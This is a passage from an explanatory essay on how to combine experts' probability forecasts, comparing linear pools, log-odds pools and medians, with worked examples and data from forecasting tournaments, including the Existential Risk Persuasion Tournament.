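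$$0.7\times 10\%+0.3\times 15\%=11.5\%.$$

Since 30% of people actually say west, that answer is surprisingly popular, and the method picks it. The method works here because people who know the answer can also see why others would get it wrong, while those who are wrong don't realize they are missing anything.

Forecasting is harder than answering geography questions because nobody can look up the answer. Rutchick and colleagues tested the method on 216 American football games, 110 races in the 2018 US elections and 465 basketball games. They compared it with a simple majority vote, a vote weighted by people's confidence, and statistical forecasts from the website FiveThirtyEight. The table shows the share of outcomes each method predicted correctly.

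| Group | Majority | Confidence-weighted | Surprisingly popular | FiveThirtyEight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football, everyone | 53.9% | 55.6% | 51.4% | 62.0% |
| Football, top quiz scorers | 59.0% | 59.7% | 60.2% | 62.0% |
| Elections, everyone | 79.1% | 79.6% | 80.0% | 86.4% |
| Elections, self-declared experts | 77.3% | 76.4% | 71.8% | 86.4% |
| Elections, top quiz scorers | 79.6% | 80.0% | 82.7% | 86.4% |
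| Basketball, mostly keen fans | 65.9% | 65.5% | 67.3% | 68.2% |

The surprisingly popular method beat the majority vote among people with proven knowledge, but by only 2.5 football games, 3.5 races and 6.5 basketball games (ties count as half). These margins are small enough to be luck. The method did badly among people who merely called themselves experts. In an earlier study of football by Lee and colleagues, the majority vote did better.

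It also produces only a yes or a no. *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd* (Martinie, Wilkening and Howe, 2020) turned the idea into a rule for pooling probabilities. Each person gives a forecast, $p_i$, and a guess at the average forecast of the others, $m_i$. The rule is a linear pool weighted in proportion to $|p_i-m_i|$, so people count for more the further they think their forecast is from the others' average. Here is how it might work for the five experts, with invented guesses.

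| Forecast | Guess at others' average | Gap in points | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 4 | 12% |
| 15% | 16% | 1 | 3% |
| 20% | 18% | 2 | 6% |
| 30% | 22% | 8 | 24% |
| 0.1% | 18% | 17.9 | 54% |

The pooled forecast is 10.2%, well below the plain average of 15.0%, because the fifth expert has more than half the weight. If the fifth expert had expected the others to say 1%, that expert's weight would fall to 6% and the pooled forecast would rise to 21.1%. An expert who says 0.1% and is surprised to find others at 20% has probably missed something the others know, whereas one who expected the disagreement has at least considered the usual view and rejected it.

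Martinie and colleagues tested the rule on 459 people's judgments of whether school science statements, such as "Omnivores only eat meat", were true. After extremizing, the rule's Brier score was 0.066 better than the plain average's and 0.062 better than an extremized average's. But the questions had settled answers. The theory behind the rule also assumes that people share a starting point and move away from it only because of real information. The rule would therefore give someone with an unfounded belief, who knows that everyone disagrees, as much weight as an expert with decisive evidence.

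All these methods need people's guesses about each other, which a plain list of forecasts does not contain. The main Good Judgment records lack these guesses, so nobody can apply the methods to those records. Anyone still collecting forecasts can easily ask for them.

### Predicting others as a test of skill

Guesses about what others will forecast can also help identify good forecasters. Helmer, Zhu and colleagues, in *Metapredictions as Tools for Identifying Talented Forecasters*, asked people to forecast events and then to predict what an average forecaster and a superforecaster would say. Those who predicted others well also tended to forecast events well. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argued for using this skill alongside ordinary accuracy scores when outcomes are decades away.

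Reciprocal scoring pays people according to how closely their forecasts match those of another group of good forecasters. If people can't see the other group's answers, they should do best by working out the truth, since the other group is trying to do the same. In the first test, 1,284 people recruited online made forecasts on ten tasks, and the researchers told one group that they would earn most by accurately predicting superforecasters' forecasts. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that this group may have assumed that superforecasters were close to the truth, which would have made honesty an easy choice. It is less clear what people would do if they had to match others no better than themselves, and skilled forecasters might be better at colluding.

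### Do confident people carry more weight?

An outlying forecaster can affect a pooled forecast directly, through the pooling formula, or indirectly, by persuading others before they give their numbers. Persuasion helps only when the persuasive forecasters are right.

Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, simulated a discussion dominated by its most confident member by pairing people who never met and taking the more confident person's answer. These answers were usually better than those of the better member of the pair, but they were worse on questions that most people got wrong. Koriat explains this by proposing that people feel confident when their answer is the one most others would give, whether or not it is correct. If so, confident people mostly reinforce the majority, and a confident outlying forecaster is an exception. Koriat assumed, but did not test,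 that the more confident person dominates a real discussion.

The confidence-weighted votes in Rutchick and colleagues' study give a rough idea of how such dominance would affect forecasts. When everyone took part, weighting votes by confidence had almost no effect. It added 3.5 correct predictions for football games and half of one for election races, and lost two for basketball games.

More worryingly, the more famous political experts in Tetlock's long study tended to be more overconfident, with a correlation of 0.33. Tetlock measured fame by how often experts advised policymakers, consulted for governments or businesses, and gave interviews. Journalists may prefer confident guests, or attention may make people overconfident. Either way, a planner who gathers forecasts from well-known experts should expect more unjustified certainty than from a random sample of the profession.

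Discussion seems to help in tournaments. In the randomized Good Judgment experiment described earlier, trained teams were less overconfident on average than trained people working alone. But group averages can't show whether one confident member swayed the others.

### A tournament that paid people to persuade each other

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, run by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2022, tested persuasion more directly. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats. They forecast risks to humanity, explained their reasoning and discussed it in teams. The institute offered bonuses to participants who both wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted others' forecasts.

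Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially move either side. Few people changed their minds, even among the most active. The median specialist ended with a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and the median superforecaster with 9%. Their forecasts of extinction differed sixfold, as mentioned earlier. Karger and colleagues note that this lack of movement would be puzzling if participants had been weighing evidence by Bayes' rule. It is less puzzling if people look for evidence that they are right, especially when no outcome will soon prove them wrong.

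Participants gave more ordinary reasons in comments under the institute's announcement. One recalled waiting more than a week for feedback, forgetting the details in the meantime, and reading notes that others had written in a hurry. Another doubted that comment threads could handle such complex disagreements and wanted calls instead. According to one commenter, 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out. The tournament therefore shows that outlying forecasters struggle to persuade near-strangers in writing on questions that nobody can settle, though a confident colleague in a meeting may have more success.

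The participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. Other studies have linked this skill to accuracy, but they used questions that resolved within months, or at most a year or so. The link may not hold for events decades away, so the finding is not yet evidence that the lower probabilities are more accurate.

There is also a simpler explanation. Suppose half the participants put some risk at 1% or less, the other half put it between 1% and 30%, and everyone assumes that others think somewhat as they do. The people with low estimates will then guess the median more accurately, whatever the true risk. Consistent with this, Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI overestimated others' long-range forecasts of AI risk.

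When 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on them and their estimates of long-term risk. Superforecasters were about as accurate as specialists answering questions in their own fields.

One of the resolved questions shows how a proxy score can mislead. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%. A proxy score would have rated a forecast of 40% as bad because it was far from both groups' forecasts. Its Brier score, however, would have been 0.36, better than the 0.95 for a forecast of 2.3%. A single surprise does not show that outlying forecasters are usually right. The next large set of questions resolves in 2030.

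## How far can one near-certain forecast move each kind of average?

An outlying forecaster can move the pooled forecast without persuading any of the other experts. If the fifth expert says 0.0001% instead of 0.1%, the linear pool hardly changes and the median doesn't change at all, but the log-odds pool falls by almost three quarters.

### The three formulas

Suppose $n$ experts with equal weights give probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$. The linear pool is their plain average:

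$$P_{\text{lin}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i$$

For the log-odds pool, we average the log odds instead:

$$\ln\frac{P_{\text{log}}}{1-P_{\text{log}}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

Equivalently, we can multiply the odds together, take the $n$th root to get pooled odds of $o$, and convert these to a probability of $o/(1+o)$. For the median, we sort the forecasts and take the middle one, or the average of the middle two if $n$ is even.

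The five experts from the first section give odds of 1/9, 3/17, 1/4, 3/7 and 1/999. The product of these odds is about 0.0000021, and its fifth root is 0.0732, which corresponds to a probability of 6.8%. The next table shows how each average changes when the fifth expert's forecast changes and the other four stay at 10%, 15%, 20% and 30%.

| Fifth expert's forecast | Linear pool | Log-odds pool | Median |
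|---|---|---|---|
| None (four experts only) | 18.8% | 17.6% | 17.5% |
| 10% | 17.0% | 15.8% | 15% |
| 1% | 15.2% | 10.4% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 15.0% | 6.8% | 15% |
| 0.0001% | 15.0% | 1.8% | 15% |
| Exactly 0% | 15.0% | 0% | 15% |
| 99.9% | 35.0% | 53.7% | 20% |

Without the fifth expert, the three averages are within 1.3 percentage points of each other, so a planner could use any of them. If the fifth expert says 0.1%, the log-odds pool is less than half of either of the other two averages. If the fifth expert says 99.9%, the log-odds pool rises above 50%, although no other expert puts the chance above 30%.

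The linear pool cannot fall below 15% because the other four forecasts add up to 75%, and a fifth of that is 15%. Once the fifth expert's forecast reaches 1%, the pool can fall only another 0.2 points. Lowering that forecast from 1% to 0.1% therefore barely changes the linear pool, but it reduces the log-odds pool by 3.6 points. No tournament has yet shown that people can tell a 0.1% chance from a 1% chance.

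### How one member's pull depends on the size of the panel

If one of $n$ experts moves from $p$ to $p'$, the linear pool moves by $(p'-p)/n$. A probability can change by at most 1, so one expert can move the pool by at most $1/n$, which is 20 percentage points in a panel of five. Reaching that limit requires moving from 0% to 100% or the reverse.

In the log-odds pool, dividing one expert's odds by $k$ divides the pooled odds by $k^{1/n}$, where $n$ is the number of experts. For example, an expert who goes from 10% to about 0.11% divides their odds by 100. This divides the pooled odds by 10 in a panel of two, but lowers them by less than 5% in a panel of a hundred.

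| Panel size | Most that one member can move the linear pool | Pooled odds divided by, if one member's odds fall 100-fold | Pooled odds divided by, if one member's odds fall a million-fold | Fall in one member's odds that halves the pooled odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 points | 10 | 1,000 | 4-fold |
| 5 | 20 points | 2.5 | 15.8 | 32-fold |
| 10 | 10 points | 1.6 | 4.0 | 1,024-fold |
| 20 | 5 points | 1.26 | 2.0 | about a million-fold |
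| 100 | 1 point | 1.05 | 1.15 | about $10^{30}$-fold |

One member can move the log-odds pool without limit in a panel of any size, because odds can always go lower. In practice, one member moves the pool a lot in a small panel and only slightly in a large one. Halving a large panel's pooled odds would take a more extreme forecast than almost anyone would give, other than exactly zero. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives a two-member example in which the log-odds pool of 0.1% and 50% is about 3%. The linear pool of the same forecasts is 25%.

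In a large panel, the effect on the log-odds pool depends on the share of members who are nearly certain. If 20 people out of 100 each divide their odds by 100, the pool moves as much as when one person out of five does so. With unequal weights, an expert with weight $w$ who divides their odds by $k$ divides the pooled odds by $k^w$, so an expert with half the total weight moves the pool as much as a member of an equally weighted panel of two.

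For small changes, we can compare members of the same panel by differentiating the log-odds formula:

$$\frac{\partial P_{\text{log}}}{\partial p_i}=\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{P_{\text{log}}(1-P_{\text{log}})}{p_i(1-p_i)}$$

The denominator $p_i(1-p_i)$ is 0.21 for the expert at 30% and about 0.001 for the fifth expert, at 0.1%. A tiny change in the fifth expert's probability therefore moves the pool about 210 times as far as an equal change by the expert at 30%. In the linear pool, the two changes have the same effect.

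If the fifth expert revises 0.1% to 0.2%, the log-odds pool rises from 6.8% to 7.8%. The expert at 30% would have to go up to 46% to have the same effect. So an expert who thinks of 0.1% and 0.2% as the same tiny number, and picks one without much thought, can move the result by a percentage point.

The median depends on the fifth expert's forecast only when it lies between the two middle forecasts of the other four, here 15% and 20%. Any forecast below 15% gives a median of 15%, and any forecast above 20% gives a median of 20%. The median offers less protection when the other four experts are sharply divided. If two say 1% and two say 50%, the fifth can move the median anywhere from 1% to 50%, a much wider range than the 20 points possible in the linear pool. The fifth expert doesn't have to be nearly certain to do this, since a forecast of 60% gives the same median as 99.9%.

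### Why one high forecast dominates a linear pool

The linear pool has looked resistant to near-certain forecasts so far, but that changes when all but one of the experts are nearly certain. Compare two panels of ten experts. In the first, nine say 10% and one says 0.1%. In the second, nine say 0.1% and one says 10%.

| Panel | Linear pool | Log-odds pool | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine at 10%, one at 0.1% | 9.0% | 6.5% | 10% |
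| Nine at 0.1%, one at 10% | 1.09% | 0.16% | 0.1% |

The outlying forecast moves the linear pool by 0.99 percentage points in both panels. But the low forecast in the first panel reduces the pooled probability by a tenth, while the high forecast in the second makes it eleven times as large. In the second panel, the one expert at 10% accounts for 92% of the sum of the ten forecasts. Even if the other nine all lowered their forecasts to 0.0001%, the pooled probability would still be 1.0%.

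More generally, a linear pool can never fall below its highest forecast divided by the number of experts. Near 100%, the same limit applies to the chance that the event won't happen. If nine engineers are 99.9% sure that a dam will hold and one is 90% sure, the pooled chance of failure is 1.09%, and 1 percentage point of that comes from the engineer who is less sure. In this sense, the least certain experts dominate a linear pool when the rest are nearly certain, whether the rest are close to 0% or to 100%.

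In the log-odds pool, the outlying forecast has an effect of the same size in both panels, dividing the pooled odds by 1.6 in the first and multiplying them by 1.6 in the second.

Whether the asymmetry matters depends on the decision. A planner whose costs rise in proportion to the probability may not care about a shift of one percentage point in either direction. But an insurer pricing a policy would charge about eleven times as much at a probability of 1.09% as at 0.1%.

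### Exact zeros and hundreds

When log odds are averaged, a single forecast of exactly 0% makes the pooled forecast 0%, because its log odds are minus infinity and averaging them with finite log odds still gives minus infinity. Similarly, a single forecast of 100% makes the pooled forecast 100%. This holds for any panel size and any positive weight.

Allard, Comunian and Renard (2012), in *Probability Aggregation Methods in Geoscience*, call this the 0/1 forcing property. They review ways of combining evidence about questions such as which type of rock lies at a certain spot, and they find the property convenient for reproducing the order in which layers of sediment form. If one source establishes that a certain layer cannot lie directly on another, the pooled forecast should also give that arrangement zero probability, regardless of the other sources.

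*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls the same property the veto effect and also presents it as an advantage. It models a neural network as a group of agents and uses probabilities partly to represent what each agent wants, so a veto lets any agent block an outcome it finds unacceptable. But in forecasting, an expert's strong dislike of an outcome is no reason to think it impossible, and a 0% forecast makes the pooled probability zero even when the forecast is wrong.

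*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) compares two formal procedures for combining experts' judgments. It uses linear pooling rather than averaging logarithms, and lists the veto, in which a single 0% forecast makes the pooled result 0%, among the potential problems of averaging logarithms. In a linear pool of five equally weighted forecasts, one 0% makes the result a fifth lower than the average of the other four.

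The veto is especially awkward because people often write 0% when they mean a small number. Suppose the fifth expert believes the chance is 0.4% but has to answer in whole percentages. Rounding the forecast to 0% changes the log-odds pool from 8.8% to 0%. The raw Good Judgment forecasts include exact zeros or hundreds on every question, so applying the log-odds formula to all of them would give 0%, 100% or no answer each time.

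Averaging log odds gives no result when one expert forecasts 0% and another 100%, because their log odds are minus infinity and plus infinity, and the sum is undefined. Defining the result as 50% would be arbitrary, because as two forecasts approach 0% and 100%, their average can approach any value, depending on how fast each forecast moves. Forecasts of 0.1% and 99.9% average to 50%, but 0.0001% and 99.9% average to 3.1%, and 0.1% and 99.9999% average to 96.9%. The linear pool and the median both give 50% for forecasts of 0% and 100%.

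Allard and colleagues call this situation a deadlock and note that it can arise when data are inconsistent. With more than two possible outcomes, it can arise even if no expert is certain which one will happen. Suppose three experts forecast a race between three horses, and each rules out a different horse. Every horse then has a pooled probability of zero, and no rescaling can make three zeros add up to 100%.

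Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, and Neyman keep the mathematics sound by defining this kind of pool only for experts who give every possibility some chance. But anyone with real forecasts must still decide how to handle the zeros, such as by removing them or replacing them with a small positive number.

### The spread in forecasts of human extinction

All of these effects appear in data from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, Grilo (2024) converted each participant's probability of extinction by 2100 into a constant annual risk. For example, a 50% chance by 2100 becomes 0.885% a year over 78 years. Grilo then removed the exact zeros and calculated several averages.

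| Cause of extinction | Mean annual risk | Median | Log-odds pool | Highest average divided by lowest | Zeros removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 0.165% | 0.0287% | 0.0136% | 12 | 5 of 157 |
| AI | 0.120% | 0.0129% | 0.00548% | 22 | 7 of 163 |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.0208% | 0.00128% | 0.000937% | 22 | 10 of 161 |
| Natural causes, except pathogens | 0.00840% | 0.0000641% | 0.0000469% | 179 | 9 of 159 |

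The mean here is the linear pool of the annual risks. If the annual risk from AI stayed constant until 2100, the mean would imply an 8.9% chance of extinction by then, the median 1.0% and the log-odds pool 0.43%. Someone could quote any of these as the tournament's estimate, and each would give a very different impression of what the participants thought.

The individual forecasts differ far more than the averages do. For AI, the forecast at the 95th percentile is about 489,000 times the one at the 5th. As Grilo notes, whether we believe the optimists or the pessimists matters much more than which average we choose.

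The gap between the mean and the other two averages comes from a few high forecasts. The highest forecast of annual extinction risk from AI was 3.19%, equivalent to about a 92% chance of extinction by 2100. It was one of 156 forecasts above zero, but accounted for about a sixth of the mean.

The effect is even stronger for natural causes. One forecast of 0.885% a year, or 50% by 2100, accounts for about 70% of the mean, which would fall from 0.0084% to 0.0025% without it. The same forecast has little effect on the log-odds pool, which would be only about 6% lower if that person had given the median forecast instead.

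Low forecasts barely affect the mean, but many of them together pull the log-odds pool below the median. A single low forecast has little effect on the log-odds pool because the panel is so large. The lowest AI forecast above zero was equivalent to a chance of about 1 in 100 billion by 2100. Although that is a billion times smaller than the median, it makes the pool only about 12% lower than if that person had given the median. In a panel of five, an equally low forecast would divide the pool by more than 60.

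If Grilo had kept the seven forecasts of 0% for AI, the mean would have fallen only from 0.120% to 0.115%. The log-odds pool would have been exactly 0%, even though the other 156 participants gave forecasts above zero.

Superforecasters gave six of those seven zeros, and 25 of the 31 across all four rows of the table, although they were only about half of the participants. Grilo finds it unreasonable to be infinitely confident that humanity will survive, and supposes that these forecasters meant the risk was astronomically low. Superforecasters also readily gave such forecasts in the Good Judgment tournament, but they are much harder to defend on a question about 2100.

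If Grilo is right about what the seven people who answered zero meant, removing their answers makes the log-odds pool too high, because it leaves out the most optimistic people in the sample. The size of the error depends on what they would have said if zero had not been allowed. If all seven had put the annual risk from AI at one in a million, the pool would be 0.0046% instead of 0.00548%. If they had matched the lowest forecast above zero, it would be 0.0023%.

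## Is it better to average probabilities or log odds?

Averaging the five experts' probabilities gives the planner a pooled forecast of 15.0%, while averaging their log odds gives 6.8%. Both methods have serious defenders, who mostly agree about the mathematics. They disagree about whether a very low forecast usually reflects strong evidence or is one opinion among several that may be wrong.

### An insider and an outsider

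Suppose two experts forecast an event. One follows the question from outside and gives the event a 10% chance, while the other has inside information and gives it 1 in 1,000. Averaging their log odds gives 1.04%, while averaging their probabilities gives 5.05%. If the insider says 1 in 10,000 instead, the insider is claiming evidence ten times as strong. Averaging log odds now gives 0.33%, but averaging probabilities still gives about 5%, which barely reflects the stronger claim.

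Neyman gives an example in which the linear pool does even worse. A monster is hiding under one of three beds. One expert looks under the first bed, sees nothing, and gives the three beds probabilities of 0.04%, 49.98% and 49.98%. The other looks under the second bed, sees nothing, and reports 49.98%, 0.04% and 49.98%. Together they have almost proved that the monster is under the third bed, but the linear pool gives that bed only 49.98%. The log-odds pool gives it 94.6%. With more than two outcomes, the log-odds pool takes the geometric mean of the experts' probabilities for each outcome and rescales the results to add up to 100%.

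If all the experts start from the same base rate, the log-odds pool equals the forecast of an imaginary expert whose evidence is as strong as the average of theirs.

One weakness of the insider example is that we know who the insider is, so we could give the insider more weight under either rule. A linear pool that gives the insider 90% of the weight comes to 1.1%, close to the result of an equally weighted log-odds pool. But that linear pool would hardly change if the insider's forecast went from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, because the outsider's 10% forecast would still contribute a full percentage point.

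### Pooling before or after shared evidence

The best-known theoretical argument for averaging log odds is that the method is externally Bayesian. This means that a group gets the same answer whether it pools its forecasts and then updates the pooled number on new evidence, or its members update separately and then pool. The idea comes from Madansky's *Externally Bayesian Groups*, which proposes that a rational group's decisions should look to an outsider like those of a single person who follows Bayes' rule.

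Suppose Ada gives an event a 10% chance and Bruno gives it 50%. Both then see evidence that they agree is nine times as likely if the event will happen as if it won't, so each should multiply their odds by nine.

| | Ada | Bruno | Linear pool | Log-odds pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the evidence | 10% | 50% | 30% | 25% |
| Both update, then we pool | 50% | 90% | 70% | 75% |
| We pool, then update the pool | – | – | 79.4% | 75% |

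Suppose two experts give an event probabilities of 10% and 50%, then both see news that multiplies the odds by nine, which moves them to 50% and 90%. Averaging their log odds gives a final forecast of 75% whether they pool before or after the news, because shared evidence adds the same amount to each expert's log odds and therefore to the average. Averaging their probabilities gives 79.4% if they pool before the news and then update the pooled forecast, but 70% if they pool after it.

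Genest, in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* (1984), proved that under certain technical conditions the log-odds pool, with weights that add up to 1, is the only formula with this property. One condition, stated in *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015), is that the pooled probability of an outcome depends only on the outcome and the probabilities the experts give it, apart from the final rescaling. *LLM-Prior* (2025), a framework for eliciting and combining probability distributions, cites the theorem as a reason to prefer the log-odds pool to the linear pool.

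For a single yes-or-no question, though, other rules besides the log-odds pool are externally Bayesian. The median of an odd number of forecasts is one, because multiplying everyone's odds by nine doesn't change their order, so the same person stays in the middle. Another is the average of the log odds after dropping the highest and lowest. External Bayesianity is therefore an argument against the linear pool, but not an argument for letting the fifth expert's 0.1% lower the forecast from 15% to 6.8%, since the median has the same property and stays at 15%.

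The argument also covers only evidence that every expert receives and interprets in the same way. *Joining and splitting models with Markov melding* (2016) notes that it does not apply when the experts hold different data. If only Bruno had learned the news, the log-odds pool would have risen to 50%, as if the news were three times as likely with the event as without it, instead of nine times. *Dual Boundary Condition Inference* (2026) contrasts external Bayesianity with Dietrich and List's requirement that one expert's private evidence move the pool by its full strength. That requirement leads to multiplying the experts' odds instead of averaging their log odds.

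### If one expert is right and nobody knows which

The simplest argument for averaging probabilities starts from a different picture of the experts. Suppose one of them has taken all the available information into account and gives the correct probability, while the others add nothing. Suppose also that we can't tell who the good one is, even after seeing the numbers. If each of $n$ experts is equally likely to be the good one, the ordinary rules of probability give

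$$P(\text{event})=\sum_{i=1}^{n}P(\text{expert } i \text{ is right})\times p_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i,$$

which is the linear pool. For the five experts the answer is 15.0%, and it should barely depend on whether the fifth says 0.1% or 0.0001%. There is a one-in-five chance that this expert is right and the event almost certainly won't happen, and a four-in-five chance that someone else is right.

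This is the main argument of *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a LessWrong forum post that drew replies from several people who favor log odds. The argument works well when, for example, an analyst has two models built on incompatible assumptions, such as that a disease spreads through the air or that it spreads only by touch, and can say how likely each assumption is. It applies less well to human experts, since most of them know something useful and have already made some allowance for being wrong.

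The same picture leads to an objection to external Bayesianity. New evidence about the event is often also evidence about the experts, because some of them expected it more than others did. Suppose Ada and Bruno agree that the news had a 90% chance of arriving if the event was coming and a 10% chance if it wasn't. Ada then expected it with a probability of 18% (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1), and Bruno with a probability of 50%. If one of them is right and both began with equal credibility, the news raises the chance that Bruno is the right one from 50% to 73.5%. The new weighted average is

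$$0.265\times 50\%+0.735\times 90\%=79.4\%,$$

the same as pooling first and updating afterwards. The linear pool seemed inconsistent only because we kept the weights equal after learning that Bruno deserved more. The log-odds pool has the opposite trouble. If we give Bruno the same extra weight, it comes to 83.4% instead of 75%, so it stays consistent only as long as we refuse to learn anything about the experts.

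How much this objection matters depends on how much one surprise should change our opinion of an expert. If Ada used a bad model, we should trust her much less. If her forecast was sensible given what she knew, she was unlucky, and her next forecast deserves about as much weight as before. Still, the objection shows that rationality does not always require external Bayesianity with fixed weights.

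### Events that exclude each other

The probabilities of mutually exclusive events should sum to the probability that one of them happens, but averages of log odds often break this rule. In the LessWrong post's example, exactly one of three events must happen. Each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two.

| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 100% |
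| Expert 2 | 25% | 50% | 25% | 100% |
| Expert 3 | 25% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| Linear pool | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 100% |
| Log-odds pool, one event at a time | 32.5% | 32.5% | 32.5% | 97.4% |

The log-odds pool also gives "A or B" a probability of 67.5%, although it gives A and B only 32.5% each, which adds up to 65%. The gap is small here, but near-certain forecasts make it large. If we treat each of Neyman's three beds as a separate yes-or-no question, the log-odds pool gives them 2.0%, 2.0% and 49.98%, a total of 54%. Someone who trusted these numbers would sell three tickets, one for each bed, for a total of 54 cents, with each ticket paying $1 if the monster is under its bed. A buyer who bought all three would be certain to collect $1.

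Defenders of log odds reply that we should pool whole distributions. Pettigrew (2022) defines how to do this in *Aggregating agents with opinions about different propositions*. We first pool the experts' probabilities for each possible state of the world and rescale the results to add up to 100%. We then add up the probabilities of the states in which an event happens, so the answers are always coherent. In the example with A, B and C, each event gets a third.

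But now the probability of A depends on how finely we divide the alternatives. If we ask the experts only whether A will happen, the pool is 32.5%. If we also ask how they split the remainder between B and C, it becomes 33.3%, although nobody has changed their mind about A. Dividing up the alternatives to A can never lower A's pooled probability. The LessWrong post objects that if we know in advance which way an answer will move our forecast, we should have moved it already. For the third bed, the pool is 49.98% if we ask only about that bed and 94.6% if we ask about all three.

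Statisticians call the missing property marginalization. A pooling rule has it if adding up the probabilities of an event's parts and then pooling gives the same answer as pooling the parts and then adding. According to *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (2013), any rule that has this property and keeps any forecast that all the experts share must be a linear pool. Genest proved that a linear pool can't also be externally Bayesian unless it always copies the same expert, so we have to give up at least one of the two properties.

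It is less clear that we should want either. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports a criticism by Lindley, and by Genest and Zidek, that a pooled forecast needn't behave like one person's belief, because it isn't one. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) goes further and argues that marginalization is a defect. In its example, a man asks two professors he has never met whether Richard Nixon lives in New Jersey or California, and how likely it is that Nixon is an extraterrestrial. If one professor thinks this is probable, the man should ignore that professor's opinion about New Jersey as well. A rule that applies fixed weights to only the probabilities for New Jersey can't use this information.

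The three-bed example illustrates the same point with two competent experts. Their forecasts for the first two beds show that the monster is under the third, but a rule that uses only their forecasts for the third bed, both 49.98%, has no basis for giving a different answer. The additivity problem may never come up for a planner with a single yes-or-no question. It becomes serious for anyone who pools forecasts for several candidates in an election, or for several causes of the same disaster, and then compares or adds the results.

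### Whether to take a bet

Suppose we can choose between $10 for certain and a gamble that pays $500 if an event happens. One expert gives the event a 10% chance and the other gives it 0.1%. Averaging the probabilities gives 5.05%, which makes the gamble worth $25.25 on average, so we should take it. Averaging the log odds gives 1.04%, which makes the gamble worth $5.22, so we should take the $10.

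If the second expert instead says 0.0000001%, or one in a billion, the linear pool stays at 5% and the gamble is still worth $25. The log-odds pool falls to about 0.001%, which makes the gamble worth half a cent. Even if the prize were $500,000, the gamble would be worth only $5.27 under the log-odds pool, so we would keep the $10, although the first expert thinks the gamble is worth $50,000. For any prize, a low enough forecast from the second expert would lead us to decline the gamble if we used the log-odds pool.

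People who favor log odds answer that a careful forecaster would almost never say one in a billion without something close to proof, such as having already seen how a coin landed. If the second expert would bet heavily at those odds, we should listen. But many experts arrive at such numbers by building a model and reporting its output, without allowing for the chance that the model is wrong. Even a reader who is 99% sure that the second expert is right should put the event's probability at about 0.1%, because there is a 1% chance that the first expert's 10% is correct. The $500,000 gamble is then worth about $500. Averaging log odds with equal weights gives a probability a hundred times lower, which would make sense only if the second expert deserved far more trust than most people do.

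The objection is therefore strongest against forecasts of one in a billion and weaker against forecasts of 0.1%, because someone who knows a subject well can plausibly be wrong less than once in a thousand times on some kinds of question.

Averaging probabilities can also give the wrong answer, for example when we average annual probabilities to estimate a lifetime. Suppose two experts put the chance that an institution will fail in any given year at 10% and 0.1%. The linear pool of 5.05% a year implies that the institution will last an average of 19.8 years, and the log-odds pool implies 96 years. But if one expert is right, and each is equally likely to be, the expected lifetime is the average of 10 years and 1,000 years, which is 505 years.

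The linear pool fails here because it keeps the annual risk at 5.05% forever, but each year without a failure makes the more pessimistic expert less credible. After ten years without a failure, the chance that this expert is right has fallen from 50% to 26%. We can avoid this problem by working out what each expert's forecast implies for the quantity we care about, then averaging the results. Grilo's mean of annual extinction risks, described in the previous section, has the same flaw. Averaging the participants' probabilities of extinction by 2100 would give less than the 8.9% implied by the mean annual risk.

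### Does the more extreme expert know more?

In the insider example, the expert with the lower forecast had the better information. If this is usually true, a pool that responds strongly to near-certain forecasts has an advantage, even when we don't know who the insider is.

A commenter on the LessWrong post simulated how this can happen. The probability of an event starts at 50% and drifts up and down as news arrives, until the event is settled. Each expert sees the current probability at one random moment and reports it, without knowing how early or late that moment was. All the experts are calibrated, but those who looked later know more, and their forecasts tend to be further from 50%. The ideal method would copy whoever looked last, but nobody knows who that is. Averaging log odds is a better substitute than averaging probabilities over a wide range of settings, and its advantage grows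 as the news becomes more dramatic.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that one expert looked at the very start and says 50%, while another looked near the end and says 99%. The right answer is 99%. Averaging the probabilities gives 74.5%, and averaging the log odds gives 90.9%.

The post's author first objected that the simulated experts were overconfident, but withdrew this after a clarification and accepted that log odds had a genuine advantage in the model. The commenter described such models as weak evidence about which method works best in practice.

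The simulation's 50% starting point matters a lot because information moves people away from the base rate, which is not always towards 0% or 100%. The LessWrong post illustrates this with a coin that someone is about to flip 20 times. One expert gives every possible sequence of heads and tails the same probability, about one in a million. The other gives one particular sequence a 10% chance. The second expert claims to know something remarkable, although the first expert's forecast for that sequence is far closer to zero.

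The insider example can be reversed in the same way. Suppose such events happen one time in a thousand. An expert who says 0.1% may know nothing beyond the base rate, while one who says 10% must have found evidence that multiplies the odds by 111. If that evidence is sound, the right answer is 10%, and the linear pool's 5.05% is much closer than the log-odds pool's 1.04%.

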